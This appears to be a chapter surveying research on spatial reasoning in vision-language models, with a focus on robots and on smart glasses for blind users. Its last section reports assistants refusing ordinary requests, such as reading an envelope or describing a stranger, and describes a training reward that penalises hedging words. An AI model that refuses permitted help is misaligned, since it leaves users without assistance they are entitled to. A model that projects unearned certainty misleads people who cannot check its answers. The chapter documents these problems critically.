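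In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs make this mistake. They took questions about relative depth from two benchmarks, EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench-3D, and called a question *consistent* if the farther object was higher in the image and *counter* if it was lower. In EmbSpatial-Bench, 81% of the questions were consistent and 11% were counter. In the rest, the objects' heights in the image were too similar to classify.

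Every model tested did worse on counter questions than on consistent ones. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest, scored 73.3% on consistent questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and 41.7% on counter ones. Training on 2 million spatial examples raised the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 54.7% to 60.9% on consistent questions but lowered it from 32.6% to 24.0% on counter ones. Its overall EmbSpatial-Bench score rose, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the decline.

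The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Qwen3-VL-235B's two results average 69.6% with EmbSpatial-Bench's own mix of consistent and counter questions. The average would be 57.5% in a place where half the comparisons are counter cases, perhaps a workshop with shelves, cables and hanging tools.

Ordinary photos also contain other depth cues, including size and overlap. To separate the effect of height from these cues, Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a computer-generated corridor in which objects can sit anywhere on the floor, walls or ceiling. They kept two objects at fixed distances and moved each through 16 positions around the tunnel, giving 256 arrangements with the same correct answer. They then measured the probability the model gave that answer, where 0.5 means neither answer was favoured. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 0.78 when height suggested the correct answer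 and 0.36 when it suggested the wrong one, so in the second case it leaned towards the wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 0.95 and 0.88. Very large-scale training seems to reduce reliance on height considerably without eliminating it.

The last step was to look for the confusion in the models' internal vectors. Min and colleagues asked the same question twice with the objects swapped, for example "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?". Subtracting one internal vector from the other leaves mostly the part that encodes the relation. They averaged these differences for each relation to get a direction, and compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Let $s_{\text{match}}$ be the average cosine for the two pairs that the shortcut links (above with far, below with close), and $s_{\text{clash}}$ the average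 for the two opposite pairs (above with close, below with far). Their index of confusion is half the gap between these averages:

$$\text{VD-EI} = \frac{s_{\text{match}} - s_{\text{clash}}}{2}$$

A value of zero means that the model keeps height and distance separate, and a positive value means that "above" and "far" point partly in the same direction. The reported values were all positive, ranging from 0.28 to 0.61.

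The researchers also measured how steadily each model encoded distance, by checking whether the far/close differences from many images pointed in the same direction. The models always encoded distance less steadily than left/right or up/down. Models with a steadier distance direction in the tunnel tended to do better on counter questions in real photos (correlations of 0.76 and 0.80), but this doesn't prove that the steadier encoding caused the better answers. Testers can't use this probe on most commercial models because it requires access to the model's internals, but they can sort questions into consistent and counter groups for any model.

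### Control tests

A tester can run several checks on any benchmark, or better, on images from the product's own camera.

The simplest test is to remove the image. On OmniSpatial's traffic questions, GPT-4-turbo scored 41% from the text alone, compared with 26% for guessing. On MV-RoboBench's action-planning questions, the same model scored 42% without images, while GPT-4.1 scored 30% with them. The wording of the options evidently reveals some of the answers. ReVSI includes a subtler version, which removes only the frames that show the object being counted. The correct count is then zero, and a model that still reports two chairs is relying on what rooms usually contain.

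Mirroring an image swaps left and right but doesn't change distances or heights. A model fails the test if it answers "left" for both the original and the mirrored image, or if it gives a different distance for each. Testers should leave out questions that depend on written signs or on which side of the road people drive, because their correct answers can change in a mirrored scene.

A tester can reword a question just by swapping the objects. The answers to "Is the van closer than the bicycle?" and "Is the bicycle closer than the van?" can't both be yes. A model that always says yes gets half of these questions right, so the tester should give credit for a pair only when both answers are correct.

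Moving the camera helps reveal whether a model judges distance by an object's height in the image. Suppose two lamps hang 1.5 m above the floor, 2 m and 4 m away. From a camera at 1.8 m, the nearer lamp appears 150 pixels below the horizon and the farther one 75 pixels below it, so the farther lamp is higher in the image. From 1.2 m, they appear 150 and 75 pixels above the horizon, so the farther lamp is lower. Crouching by 60 cm reverses the lamps' order in the image, but the same lamp is still nearer, so the model's answer should stay the same.

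Comparing the model's answers with each other can also reveal errors. If it puts the table 2 m from the door and the chair 1 m from the table, the chair can't be 5 m from the door. This check needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on thousands of recordings from real use. It misses errors that leave the answers consistent, such as doubling every distance.

### Remedies and how far their gains carry over

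The most common remedy is to train on more spatial questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 6,900 varied examples raised its OmniSpatial score by 7.8 points, whereas 200,000 template-based examples raised it by 1.3. Adding the OmniSpatial examples to another team's spatial training raised the VSI-Bench score from 41.7% to 43.7%, but the score for distances in metres fell from 19.6% to 15.1%. For a car or a robot, that loss would outweigh the overall gain.

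Fu and colleagues trained the model to represent a 3D scene internally. Their method, S-Mind, adds a few tokens after the photos and trains the model to encode in them where each part of each photo lies in 3D and where each camera stood. When the model starts reasoning from a new viewpoint, it produces these tokens again for that viewpoint. After this training, the probe recovered 65% of the points in the other photos, compared with at most 16% after ordinary training. The table gives the accuracy they report for Qwen3.5-4B, in percent.

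| Training | MindCube-Tiny | SPAR-Bench | BLINK | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added spatial training | 46.3 | 46.2 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| Worked examples | 72.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 44.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.8 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 47.8 |
| S-Mind | 88.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 54.3 |

Some of the training questions came from the makers of MindCube and SPAR-Bench, but none came from BLINK or ViewSpatial. Reinforcement learning added 30 points on MindCube-Tiny and nothing on BLINK. With a larger version of the model, it lowered the BLINK score by 7.5 points. S-Mind's gains carried over better, at about 10 points on BLINK and 13 on ViewSpatial, but these were still far smaller than its 42-point gain on MindCube-Tiny. Gains measured on questions similar to the training data are likely to shrink in the product.

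Giving models depth information has produced mixed results. When Feng and colleagues added depth maps to the images in MV-RoboBench, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 3 points, while the scores of two smaller models hardly changed. Another model had estimated these maps from the same images, so they contained no new measurements. The experiment shows that some VLMs make little use of depth in this form. Depth measured by lidar or a depth camera could still help a model trained to use it.

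A model can also use tools to reconstruct the scene in 3D and inspect it before answering. Fu and colleagues tested one such system, SpatialClaw, with Qwen3.5-4B. The system scored 57% on MindCube-Tiny, compared with 46% for the model alone, but took an average of 112 s per question. A person walking at 1.3 m/s covers about 145 m in that time. S-Mind took 1.4 s on a data-centre processor, which would leave about a second of the 2.5 s allowed for the branch warning.

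Adding artificial views of the scene raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on OmniSpatial's perspective questions by 2 points, but lowered GPT-4.1's score by nearly 2 points on MV-RoboBench, where the cameras film cluttered tables at close range.

There is little evidence that any of these gains improve performance on physical tasks. Among the stronger models on MV-RoboBench, those that did better on the spatial questions also did better on the action questions. But the action questions are still multiple-choice questions about pictures, so the models didn't have to move an arm or meet a deadline. Even so, several models that did well on OmniSpatial's single images scored close to chance on MV-RoboBench. To find out whether a remedy helps a physical product, the developer has to test the device with and without it and count missed obstacles or failed grasps.

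### From a score to errors per hour

Suppose a wearer of smart glasses asks $n$ = 30 spatial questions an hour, and the model answers with accuracy $a$ = 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra's score on MindCube-Tiny. The expected number of wrong answers is

$$n(1-a) = 30 \times 0.158 \approx 4.7 \text{ per hour}$$

Most of the wrong answers will be harmless. If one question in ten concerns something that could injure the wearer, such as a step, and half the wrong answers err in the dangerous direction, the wearer will get 4.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.24 dangerous answers an hour, or about one every four hours. The wearer will catch some of these errors by using a cane.

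The result is useful for checking whether a model is anywhere near good enough, and this one plainly isn't. It is only a rough forecast, because the 30 questions, the one in ten and the half are guesses until someone records how people use the glasses. MindCube's questions are also multiple choice, and guessing gets 32% of them right. If the model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, it can work out about 77% of the answers, and without options it would make 7 errors an hour instead of 4.7.

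The calculation also assumes that dangerous questions are as easy as the rest, but the branch example suggests they may be harder. Errors will come in clusters. A wearer who passes the same badly lit staircase every day may get the same wrong answer each time, while another wearer gets no wrong answers for a month.

Benchmarks are also too small to establish that serious errors are rare. If a model answered all 1,050 questions in MindCube-Tiny correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.29% (3/1,050) at the 95% confidence level. *MTBF Model for AVs* derived a limit on severe misses of one in 10,000 for highway driving, which is roughly 29 times lower. To support that figure, a tester would need about 30,000 independent cases from the actual operating conditions, with no severe misses.

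## Comparing the model's sense of space with people's

Suppose a robot and a person face each other across a table with a cup at each end. The person asks which cup is clean, and the robot answers, "The cup on the left." That is true from the robot's viewpoint, but the robot's left is the person's right, so the person reaches for the wrong cup. A benchmark that scores answers from the camera's viewpoint would mark the robot's answer correct.

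Smart glasses avoid part of the problem because the camera sits on the user's head, but people reach from their shoulders. Suppose a wearer has turned their head 40° to the right, and a cup appears 30° left of the image's centre. The cup is then 10° to the right of where their chest points. If they hear "on the left" and reach to the left of their body, their hand moves away from the cup.

A model therefore needs both accuracy and spatial alignment, the degree to which it describes and judges space the way the people who rely on it do.

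### Frames of reference

A frame of reference is the viewpoint that gives words such as "left" or "in front" their meaning. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three types, following the linguist Stephen Levinson. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north. An intrinsic frame uses an object's own front, so "in front of the car" means near its bonnet. A relative frame uses a viewer's position, which may be the speaker's or the listener's. In one of the paper's scenes, a ball is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car for a woman standing nearby, and to the right from the car's viewpoint. English speakers who don't name a viewpoint usually mean their own.

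Objects without a front, such as balls, are ambiguous in another way. Suppose a cup stands between a speaker and a ball. English speakers treat the ball as facing them, so they say the cup is in front of it, but they keep their own left and right. Tamil speakers also treat the ball as facing them, but they swap left and right, as they would for a person. Hausa speakers tend to treat the ball as facing the same way they do, so they say the cup is behind it.

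Lee and colleagues tested nine VLMs on computer-generated scenes in which one object circles another in steps of 10°. In some scenes both objects are balls, and in others a basketball circles something with a clear front, such as a car, sofa or dog, with a human figure nearby as the listener. The models answer questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" Each question either names no viewpoint or specifies the camera's, the listener's or the car's.

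People accept "in front" for positions slightly off to one side, so the researchers compared the model's probability of answering yes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a smooth curve:

$$\lambda(\theta) = \frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the direction in the question and the ball's actual direction. For "in front", the curve is 1 when the ball is straight in front, 0.5 when it is directly to one side and 0 when it is behind. The model's error is the root-mean-square difference between its probabilities and this curve.

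Other measures test consistency. The probability of "in front" should be the same for a ball 30° to the left of straight ahead and one 30° to the right. The probabilities of "left" and "right" should add up to one. Changing the ball's colour or size should not change any of these probabilities.

Six of the nine models followed the English convention and used the camera's viewpoint by default, while the other three showed no clear preference. In scenes with objects that have a clear front, GPT-4o answered 78% of the questions correctly when the prompt specified the camera's viewpoint. When the prompt specified the listener's or the object's viewpoint, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's answers about opposite directions were not significantly more consistent than random answers.

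The researchers also put the questions to GPT-4o in 109 languages. In Tamil, its answers fit the English convention (error 0.40) better than the one Tamil speakers prefer (0.55). In Hausa, the figures were 0.41 and 0.53. Hausa allows the English reading, but speakers favour it less and may find it confusing. A Hausa speaker who hears that a step is "in front of" a bin could expect the step to be on the wrong side of the bin. The researchers used machine translation for the prompts, so some of the mismatch may come from the wording.

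Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *FrameEvidence*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They showed each model the same photos or renderings three times and asked where one object was relative to another, using the camera's heading, then a named object's orientation, then an axis of the surroundings. At least two of the three correct answers differed, so a model couldn't get all three right by repeating one answer. GPT-5.6 did best when given two worked examples, getting all three answers right in 5 of 48 sets. Random guessing would do so in about one set. Nine of the ten open models didn't do so in any.

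These results probably understate what the two commercial models can do. The questions were in Chinese, and the researchers set GPT-5.6 to low reasoning effort and limited Claude to 32 output tokens, too few to work through a viewpoint step by step. But a product that has to answer within a second or two would face similar limits.

One remedy is to answer in more than one frame of reference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, use the example "Find the plant right of the sofa". If the sofa faces the robot, the plant on the sofa's own right is on the robot's left, and a robot that interprets "right" from its own camera's view goes to the wrong plant. The researchers trained VLMs to describe both relations without requiring the user to name a viewpoint. If describing both takes six extra words, speaking them at 150 words a minute adds 2.4 s, nearly all the time allowed for the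 branch warning. For smart glasses, "on your left" is usually enough, provided the system corrects for the direction of the wearer's head.

### Taking another person's viewpoint

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective taking. Level 1 is working out whether another person can see an object, and Level 2 is working out how the object looks to them or where it is from their position. A robot needs Level 1 to tell whether a worker can see its arm coming, and Level 2 to tell which jar the worker means by "the jar on the left".

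Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, photographed toy minifigures, each with one object, in 144 arrangements. They varied the object's position, the direction the figure faced and the height of the camera. Nine models answered seven questions about each picture. Most counted and identified the contents almost perfectly. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time about whether the figure could see the object, but no other model exceeded 59%, and guessing gives 50%. When asked where the object was from the figure's viewpoint, GPT-4o scored 59% and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google built for robots, scored 40%, while guessing gives roughly a third.

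A model might fail these questions because it can't identify which way the figure is facing. The researchers tested this by putting the correct direction in the prompt, but scores on the Level 1 question barely rose. Claude 3 Sonnet lost marks in 39 cases because it objected that a toy cannot see, and those answers are weak evidence about its sense of space.

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models and 22 students on 241 items about visual perspective and 100 about people's intentions. For the perspective items, the researchers adapted Jean Piaget's Three Mountain Task, in which a child picks the picture that shows what someone on another side of a miniature landscape sees. They replaced the mountains with groups of cans and the other person with a doll. Every model beat the 25% chance level on intentions, and GPT-4o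 came close to human performance. No model beat the 29% chance level on perspective, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Besides testing different abilities, the two sets show different scenes, with everyday scenes in the intention items and laboratory arrangements in most perspective items. The human baseline is also high partly because the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants answered correctly. Even so, scores below chance suggest that the models repeatedly made the same mistake.

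Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested for that mistake directly. They showed 103 models a card with text on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey saw. The option marked correct was the text rotated 180°. On average, models chose it 9% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and 76% of all answers repeated the text as it appeared from the camera's position. The answer key is questionable, because the paper describes the card as upright, and someone behind an upright card would see its back. But in a separate task that only required rotating the text, the 24 models tested averaged just 26%.

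The models' accuracy also depends on which way a person is facing. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed four OpenAI models a person from above and asked whether a symbol was on the person's left or right. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the person faced within 45° of the viewer's direction, and 19% when the person faced nearly the opposite way. The reasoning model o3 scored 61% and 66% in those cases, but only 50% when the person faced between 90° and 135° away. This dip would fit a rule like "swap left and right if the person faces me", which fails when someone stands at the corner of a table. People remain accurate at all angles but take longer as the angle grows.

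The way models encode images may partly explain this weakness. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that shifting the image patches' position codes by half the image grid reversed 78% to 84% of the left/right answers that had matched the objects' positions. In the open models it tested, "left" largely means the left of the image. Newer models have improved on some viewpoint tests but still score low on ViewSpatial.

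A robot with a depth camera doesn't have to leave this step to the model. If it knows an object's position $(x_o, y_o)$, a person's position $(x_p, y_p)$ and the direction $\varphi$ the person faces, the object's bearing from that person is

$$\beta = \operatorname{atan2}(y_o - y_p,\; x_o - x_p) - \varphi$$

with positive angles to the left. Suppose a person stands 2 m in front of the robot, facing it, and a cup is 1 m ahead of the robot and 0.5 m to its left. The formula gives 153° − 180° = −27°, so the cup is on the person's right. Ordinary software does this reliably, but it still needs the person's facing direction, which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 got right for only 65% of the minifigures. A dedicated body-pose detector may be a better source.

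### Requirements for spatial alignment, with a test for each

The most basic requirement is that the model and the user share a frame of reference. To test this, the developer can arrange objects so that the correct answer differs between the camera's, the user's and the object's frames, and let users phrase requests in their own words and languages. The developer can then measure how often the user's hand or the robot reaches the intended object. The test should include native speakers of every language the product supports.

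To test how well a model takes another person's viewpoint, a tester can move a person around the table in steps of, say, 15° and report accuracy at each position, because an average is misleading. GPT-4o averaged 50% across the four ranges of angle, although it performed well when beside a person and very poorly when opposite one.

The model and the user should also agree on which objects matter. *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of this in driving. Given one of 1,423 road images, a model places the vehicles, signs and traffic lights on a 10 × 10 grid representing the road from above, and chooses words for the direction and distance between objects. The human prior is a record of where people looked, which the researchers project onto the same grid and use to weight errors. If the model gets the direction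 between two cars wrong by three steps on an eight-point circle, and the cars have attention weights of 3 and 4, the error is multiplied by the average weight, giving 3 × 3.5 = 10.5.

People scored 0.94 out of 1 for placing objects on the grid, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.51. Gaze weighting lowered the layout scores of all seven commercial models, including GPT-4o's, which dropped from 0.34 to 0.20. This suggests the models make a disproportionate share of their errors on what people look at, though the weighted and unweighted scales may not be directly comparable. Showing GPT-4o three completed grids as examples raised its accuracy on distance words from 35% to 44%.

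Gaze is an imperfect guide to priority because people sometimes overlook important objects. If nobody noticed a cyclist at the edge of the road, she gets a low weight, and a model that misses her loses few points. Developers can avoid this by using gaze to raise an object's weight but never to lower it below the weight the hazard analysis requires.

Judgements of reachability and danger are harder to compare, because the right answer depends on the person. A cup 75 cm away is within reach for some users but not others. A tester can move a cup away in small steps until the model's answer changes from "within reach" to "out of reach", then compare that distance with the farthest the user can reach without leaning. For danger, users and the model can each rank the same scenes from safest to most dangerous. The tester should examine large disagreements individually, since either the users or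 the model may be wrong.

The confidence a user hears in the model's wording has to match how often the model is right. If the glasses say the path is "probably clear", one wearer may take that to mean a 70% chance and another 95%. The tester can ask users what probability they attach to each phrase and check how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. The model should also be accurate enough for the decision the user is making. Even if "probably clear" were right 95% of the time, the remaining 5% risk would be fifty times the 0.1% threshold for the most harmful misses.

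### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on the same items or on different ones. Error consistency measures the overlap. It uses Cohen's kappa, which compares how often both observers are right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement $p_e$ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 74% of items, then

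$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

With 100 items, this means that both are right on 67 and both wrong on 7, and each is wrong alone on 13. If the person is there to catch the model's mistakes, the 7 shared errors are the ones that get through, compared with 4 if the errors were independent and 20 if they coincided completely. For two observers with equal accuracy $a$, the share of items both get wrong is

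$$(1-a)^2 + \kappa\,a(1-a)$$

People don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), ten people judged visual grouping, and the kappa between pairs averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas from 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on image classification. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that VLMs' errors on charts differed reliably from people's. None of these tasks involves distances or hazards, so a developer would have to measure kappa on scenes from the product's use.

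Asking the same model twice is a weak check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran models three times on a path-following test and found that agreement between runs, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, with 0.78 for GPT-5.4. If a model is right 80% of the time in each run, a kappa of 0.78 means that about 16 of every 20 errors would recur on the second try.

Estimating kappa precisely requires many items. With only 100, the 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about −0.08 to 0.46. Kappa does not measure whether two wrong answers were the same. *EgoToM* (2025), a benchmark of first-person videos, measures that separately as choice consistency.

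Kappa is also harder to interpret when people and models differ in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) suggests that this difference accounts for part of the low kappa between them, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's kappa with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. If a model is 99% accurate and a person is 80% accurate, kappa is only 0.08 even when the person makes every error the model makes. A low kappa can therefore mean only that the model is more accurate, and the number of shared errors is more informative.

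### How human-like should a model be?

A model that judges space as people do should be easier to predict and correct. A supervisor who knows that a robot has trouble with glass doors and fog, as people do, can watch it more closely there, but has no reason to expect it to fail on an ordinary chair in bright light. A correction such as "a bit further left" works only if the robot and the speaker agree on which way is left and how far "a bit" is. This agreement matters most to a blind person wearing smart glasses, who often has only the spoken words to rely on.

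The opposing argument is that a model which fails where people fail is a poor check on them. Suppose a driver and a warning system each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 hazards in 1,000. If their agreement has a kappa of 0.5, both miss 55. The driver is then less likely to catch the system's mistakes, even though the similarity makes those mistakes easier to predict.

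People are also an uneven standard for measurement, as their narrower lead on VSI-Bench's size and distance questions suggests. In the driving pilot, people chose the correct distance word 76% of the time, compared with 42% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but people's average error was slightly larger. Their wrong answers were off by about three steps on a five-word scale from "adjacent to" to "far away from". Errors that large look more like slips or mixed-up objects than poor judgement of distance, but a system trained to imitate people's answers would still learn them.

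The two arguments largely concern different parts of the system. When it communicates, the system should use the user's frame of reference, meaning of "near" and words for uncertainty. Its measurements should be as accurate as the sensors allow, even when people would guess differently. If a wearer thinks of distance in steps, the glasses can convert 2.1 m into three 70 cm steps, but they shouldn't report 1.8 m just because people tend to guess that.

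A model should treat its user's priorities as a minimum and add hazards the user hasn't noticed. If it ignores the object the user is worried about, it will seem unreliable, and the user may stop listening to it. The additions matter because a model that ignores a hazard just because most people overlook it has copied a human weakness it could have compensated for. Each addition needs a short explanation, such as "cyclist behind the van", because otherwise the user may take the warning for a false alarm.

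## Smart glasses and headsets: evidence from people who rely on them

People who wear smart glasses because they can't see often have no way to check the answers they get. The diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* describes a man who asked an app whether there was any blue mould on his cheese. The app said there was none, and he would have had little reason to doubt it if a friend beside him hadn't seen the mould.

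The camera on a pair of glasses also points wherever the head points. Someone listening for a car may turn an ear towards it, which turns the camera away. Glasses free the hands, but their wearers still can't see what is in the frame. Participants in the diary study aimed a phone by hand, and the researchers judged that 77 of their 626 questions couldn't be answered from the photo, for reasons such as blur or a missing part of the scene.

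The wearer also does all the moving, so the glasses can only make sounds, which compete with other sounds the wearer needs to hear. *Beyond Physical Reach* (Varshney, Höllerer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten blind people experienced with a cane, who described finding kerbs by touch and choosing when to cross by listening to the traffic running parallel to them. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 108 studies and argues that canes and guide dogs have lasted partly because they leave hearing free, while constant audio messages can make navigation worse.

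### What the products offer

Ray-Ban Meta glasses describe scenes on request and connect to Be My Eyes, a service whose sighted volunteers look through the user's camera and answer questions. Envision Glasses and OrCam MyEye use head-mounted cameras to recognise objects, and Biped sells a device worn on the chest. Many blind people use phone apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI for the same purposes.

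Meta says its glasses describe the wearer's surroundings. A buyer could easily think this includes guidance while walking, which is a much harder task. An assessor should therefore get the maker's written position on using the glasses while moving around, including whether the wearer should stand still and whether the maker assumes they also use a cane.

Consumer Reports asked the recording artist Lachi, who is legally blind with a little usable vision, to try the Ray-Ban Meta glasses for navigation on trips across the United States. In *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, she reports that the glasses read street signs well enough to tell her which corner she was on. At New Orleans airport, she pointed them at a departure board that showed three flights to New York. They mentioned only one, which happened to be hers. She still needed her cane and an internet connection, and often found it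 quicker to ask airline staff. This is one traveller's account, but the airport incident is a useful test case because marking the answer correct would hide the fact that the glasses left out the other two flights.

### How often the answers are right

The diary study better shows how common such faults are. Its 20 participants spent two weeks in late 2024 using a phone app built on GPT-4o, which described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions. The researchers checked the output against the photos and found nothing false in about 92% of the 551 descriptions.

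The follow-up answers were much less reliable. Of the 549 questions answerable from the photos, the app answered 311 correctly (57%), gave false information for 122 (22%) and declined to answer 59. The other 57 replies were incomplete, irrelevant or lost to technical failures.

Questions about text had the worst results, with false information in 54 of 156 cases. Some of these errors were hard to notice, such as a medicine dose given as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Only 21 questions were about where something was, and about a third of the answers to them were wrong. That sample is too small for a reliable rate, but the result fits the poor benchmark results on location.

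The participants' ratings gave little sign of these problems. They rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average and chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries. Low ratings typically came from people who could check an answer straight away, by acting on it or asking someone sighted, so developers can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find errors that users don't notice.

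*StreetViewAI* (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) reports much better accuracy. Eleven blind people explored Google's street-level panoramas from a desk and asked an AI assistant 816 questions. It answered 86% correctly and 4% incorrectly, and refused 7%. The assistant also received the user's virtual location, heading and a list of nearby places from a map, and it worked from professional panoramas instead of photos taken by blind people. The questions also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the map data helped. Map data would still be worth testing in glasses, which can get a location from the wearer's phone.

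Both figures will soon be out of date because they depend on the model. The diary study's method is more useful to a developer than its 57% figure. The method is to give users the device for two weeks, keep every image and answer, and have a sighted person mark them.

### From describing a place to guiding a walk

An accurate description can still be of little use to someone walking. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first asked six blind or low-vision people to rate descriptions of street scenes. The participants preferred a short overview followed by details, with directions and with distances in metres or steps. They found generic warnings such as "watch out for cars" of little use. They disagreed about how much detail to include, which suggests that users should be able to adjust the length.

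The descriptions also made participants less afraid of moving through the scene. That is a benefit only if the descriptions are right, which someone who can't see the photo can't check. The researchers then had 25 sighted people rate a much larger set of descriptions for the accuracy of directions and distances, among other things. They note that sighted people's ratings can't replace the experience of blind users. All the ratings concern still images, so the study shows which descriptions people prefer but doesn't answer its title question about guiding them.

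*mmWalk* (2025) tests models on simulated walks. The researchers steered a virtual pedestrian along 120 routes that included uneven ground, narrow paths, high obstacles and road crossings without signals. GPT-4o wrote about 69,000 questions and reference answers. A smaller version of GPT-4o graded the models' answers from 1 to 5, and the paper converts these grades to a scale from 0 to 100. Human graders largely agreed with the grades.

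Six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 7 and 25 on spatial questions and between 10 and 54 on questions about risk. Training one of them, InternVL2-8B, on the simulated walks raised its risk score from 15 to 54 but its spatial score only from 17 to 28, which is equivalent to an average grade of 2.1 out of 5. Most of the gain didn't carry over to real outdoor video, where the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions rose only from 18.5% to 21.6%. The strongest commercial models of 2026 would probably do better, but *mmWalk* didn't test any commercial models.

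Small models matter here because they can run on the user's phone without a connection. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model to imitate a much larger model's descriptions, then rewarded it for mentioning directions, distances and hazards. They report "detection" rates of 5% for step changes, such as kerbs and stairs, and 66% for moving hazards.

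The results table gives the share of 458 captions that contain keywords for each topic, whether or not the captions are correct. A caption that invents a moving car counts towards the 66%, and distances score 100% because every caption mentions one. The 5% for steps doesn't show how many steps the model misses, because even a perfect model would score low if few of the scenes had steps. When another language model graded the captions for accuracy, the average was 2.4 out of 10.

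The reward also shapes how the model warns people. The model gains 0.40 for including a caution that the reference description contains, loses 0.30 for omitting it, and loses 0.10 for adding one that the reference lacks. A miss therefore costs 0.70 relative to a correct warning, and a false alarm costs 0.10. By the threshold formula for misses and false alarms, the model does best by warning whenever the probability of a caution in the reference exceeds

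$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.70} = 12.5\%$$

That is far above the 0.1% threshold for the most harmful misses. The reward also deducts 0.20 for phrases such as "appears to be" and "I cannot", so it trains the model to sound certain.

On a mid-range phone, the model takes 27 s to process and describe one image, and a person walks about 35 m in that time. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the delay to the phone's lack of usable hardware acceleration; on a data-centre processor, they measured 1.7 s. They acknowledge that the system isn't reliable enough for blind people to navigate independently. The 20 people who rated its demonstration videos were all sighted, and the researchers say that blind and low-vision people still have to evaluate it.

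### Giving direction while the user moves

Much of the difficulty comes from describing locations in words. A wearer told that "the bottle is on the table to your right" still has to search the right half of a table. Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues (2026) built glasses that play stereo tones instead (*Assisting the Blind to Reach Daily Objects Using Smart Glasses*). The user names an object and a detector searches the video for it. As the user's head turns, the tones change to indicate whether the object is left or right and higher or lower.

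Five blindfolded people used these glasses to reach for objects such as a red bottle or an empty chair among distractors. They took 53 s on average, compared with 126 s using Ray-Ban Meta glasses and their built-in assistant (p < 0.001), plausibly because tones keep correcting the user's aim while a spoken answer describes one moment. But blindfolded people lack the listening and search skills that blind people develop over years, so the gap could be larger or smaller for blind users. The comparison also did not test walking past hazards. Separately, one blind user tried the glasses successfully while shopping for groceries.

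Camera position also matters. Besides their survey, Varshney and colleagues recorded one blind participant in five places with matching cameras on the head and the cane. The head camera was better for tracking the person's position. The cane camera covered more of the ground and gave a fuller 3D reconstruction, but its swinging made tracking harder. Using both cameras worked best. The researchers measured the quality of the maps but did not test whether they helped anyone walk more safely.

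*mmWalk* also tested adding a view from the height of a guide dog. The extra view raised the specially trained model's risk score from 49.6 to 51.0 but lowered the scores of two models without that training, so an extra camera helps only if the model can use it. For users of a product with one camera on the head, the cane therefore remains the main way to find steps and kerbs. The survey participants also wanted devices that work with the cane rather than replace it.

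There is little evidence from real walking. Zandi and colleagues cite a review of 75 assistive systems, which found that only 39% of the projects involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design and that no system had reached the most mature levels of development. None of the user studies described here counted falls or collisions among blind people walking real streets with a multimodal model, so developers can't get an injury rate from them.

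### Refusing to answer and relying too much

Refusals also harm people, which matters because a cautious developer might respond to these error rates by having the glasses refuse anything risky. In the diary study, the app declined to read an envelope for one participant but read out another's letter in full, including details of his salary. When an app won't read a letter, the user has to show it to another person, who then knows what is in it. Lachi objected that her glasses would describe a stranger's shoes but not the person's gender, which she would have used to find a friend in a crowd.

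An imperfect answer can still help. A participant on a plane asked about the order of the buttons above his seat and got an inaccurate reply, but he found that it helped him start to make sense of the panel. Users compare the device with going without it, which may mean having no description at all. That can also be dangerous. *mmWalk* cites a survey in which more than 63% of respondents had been injured at least once while navigating outdoors.

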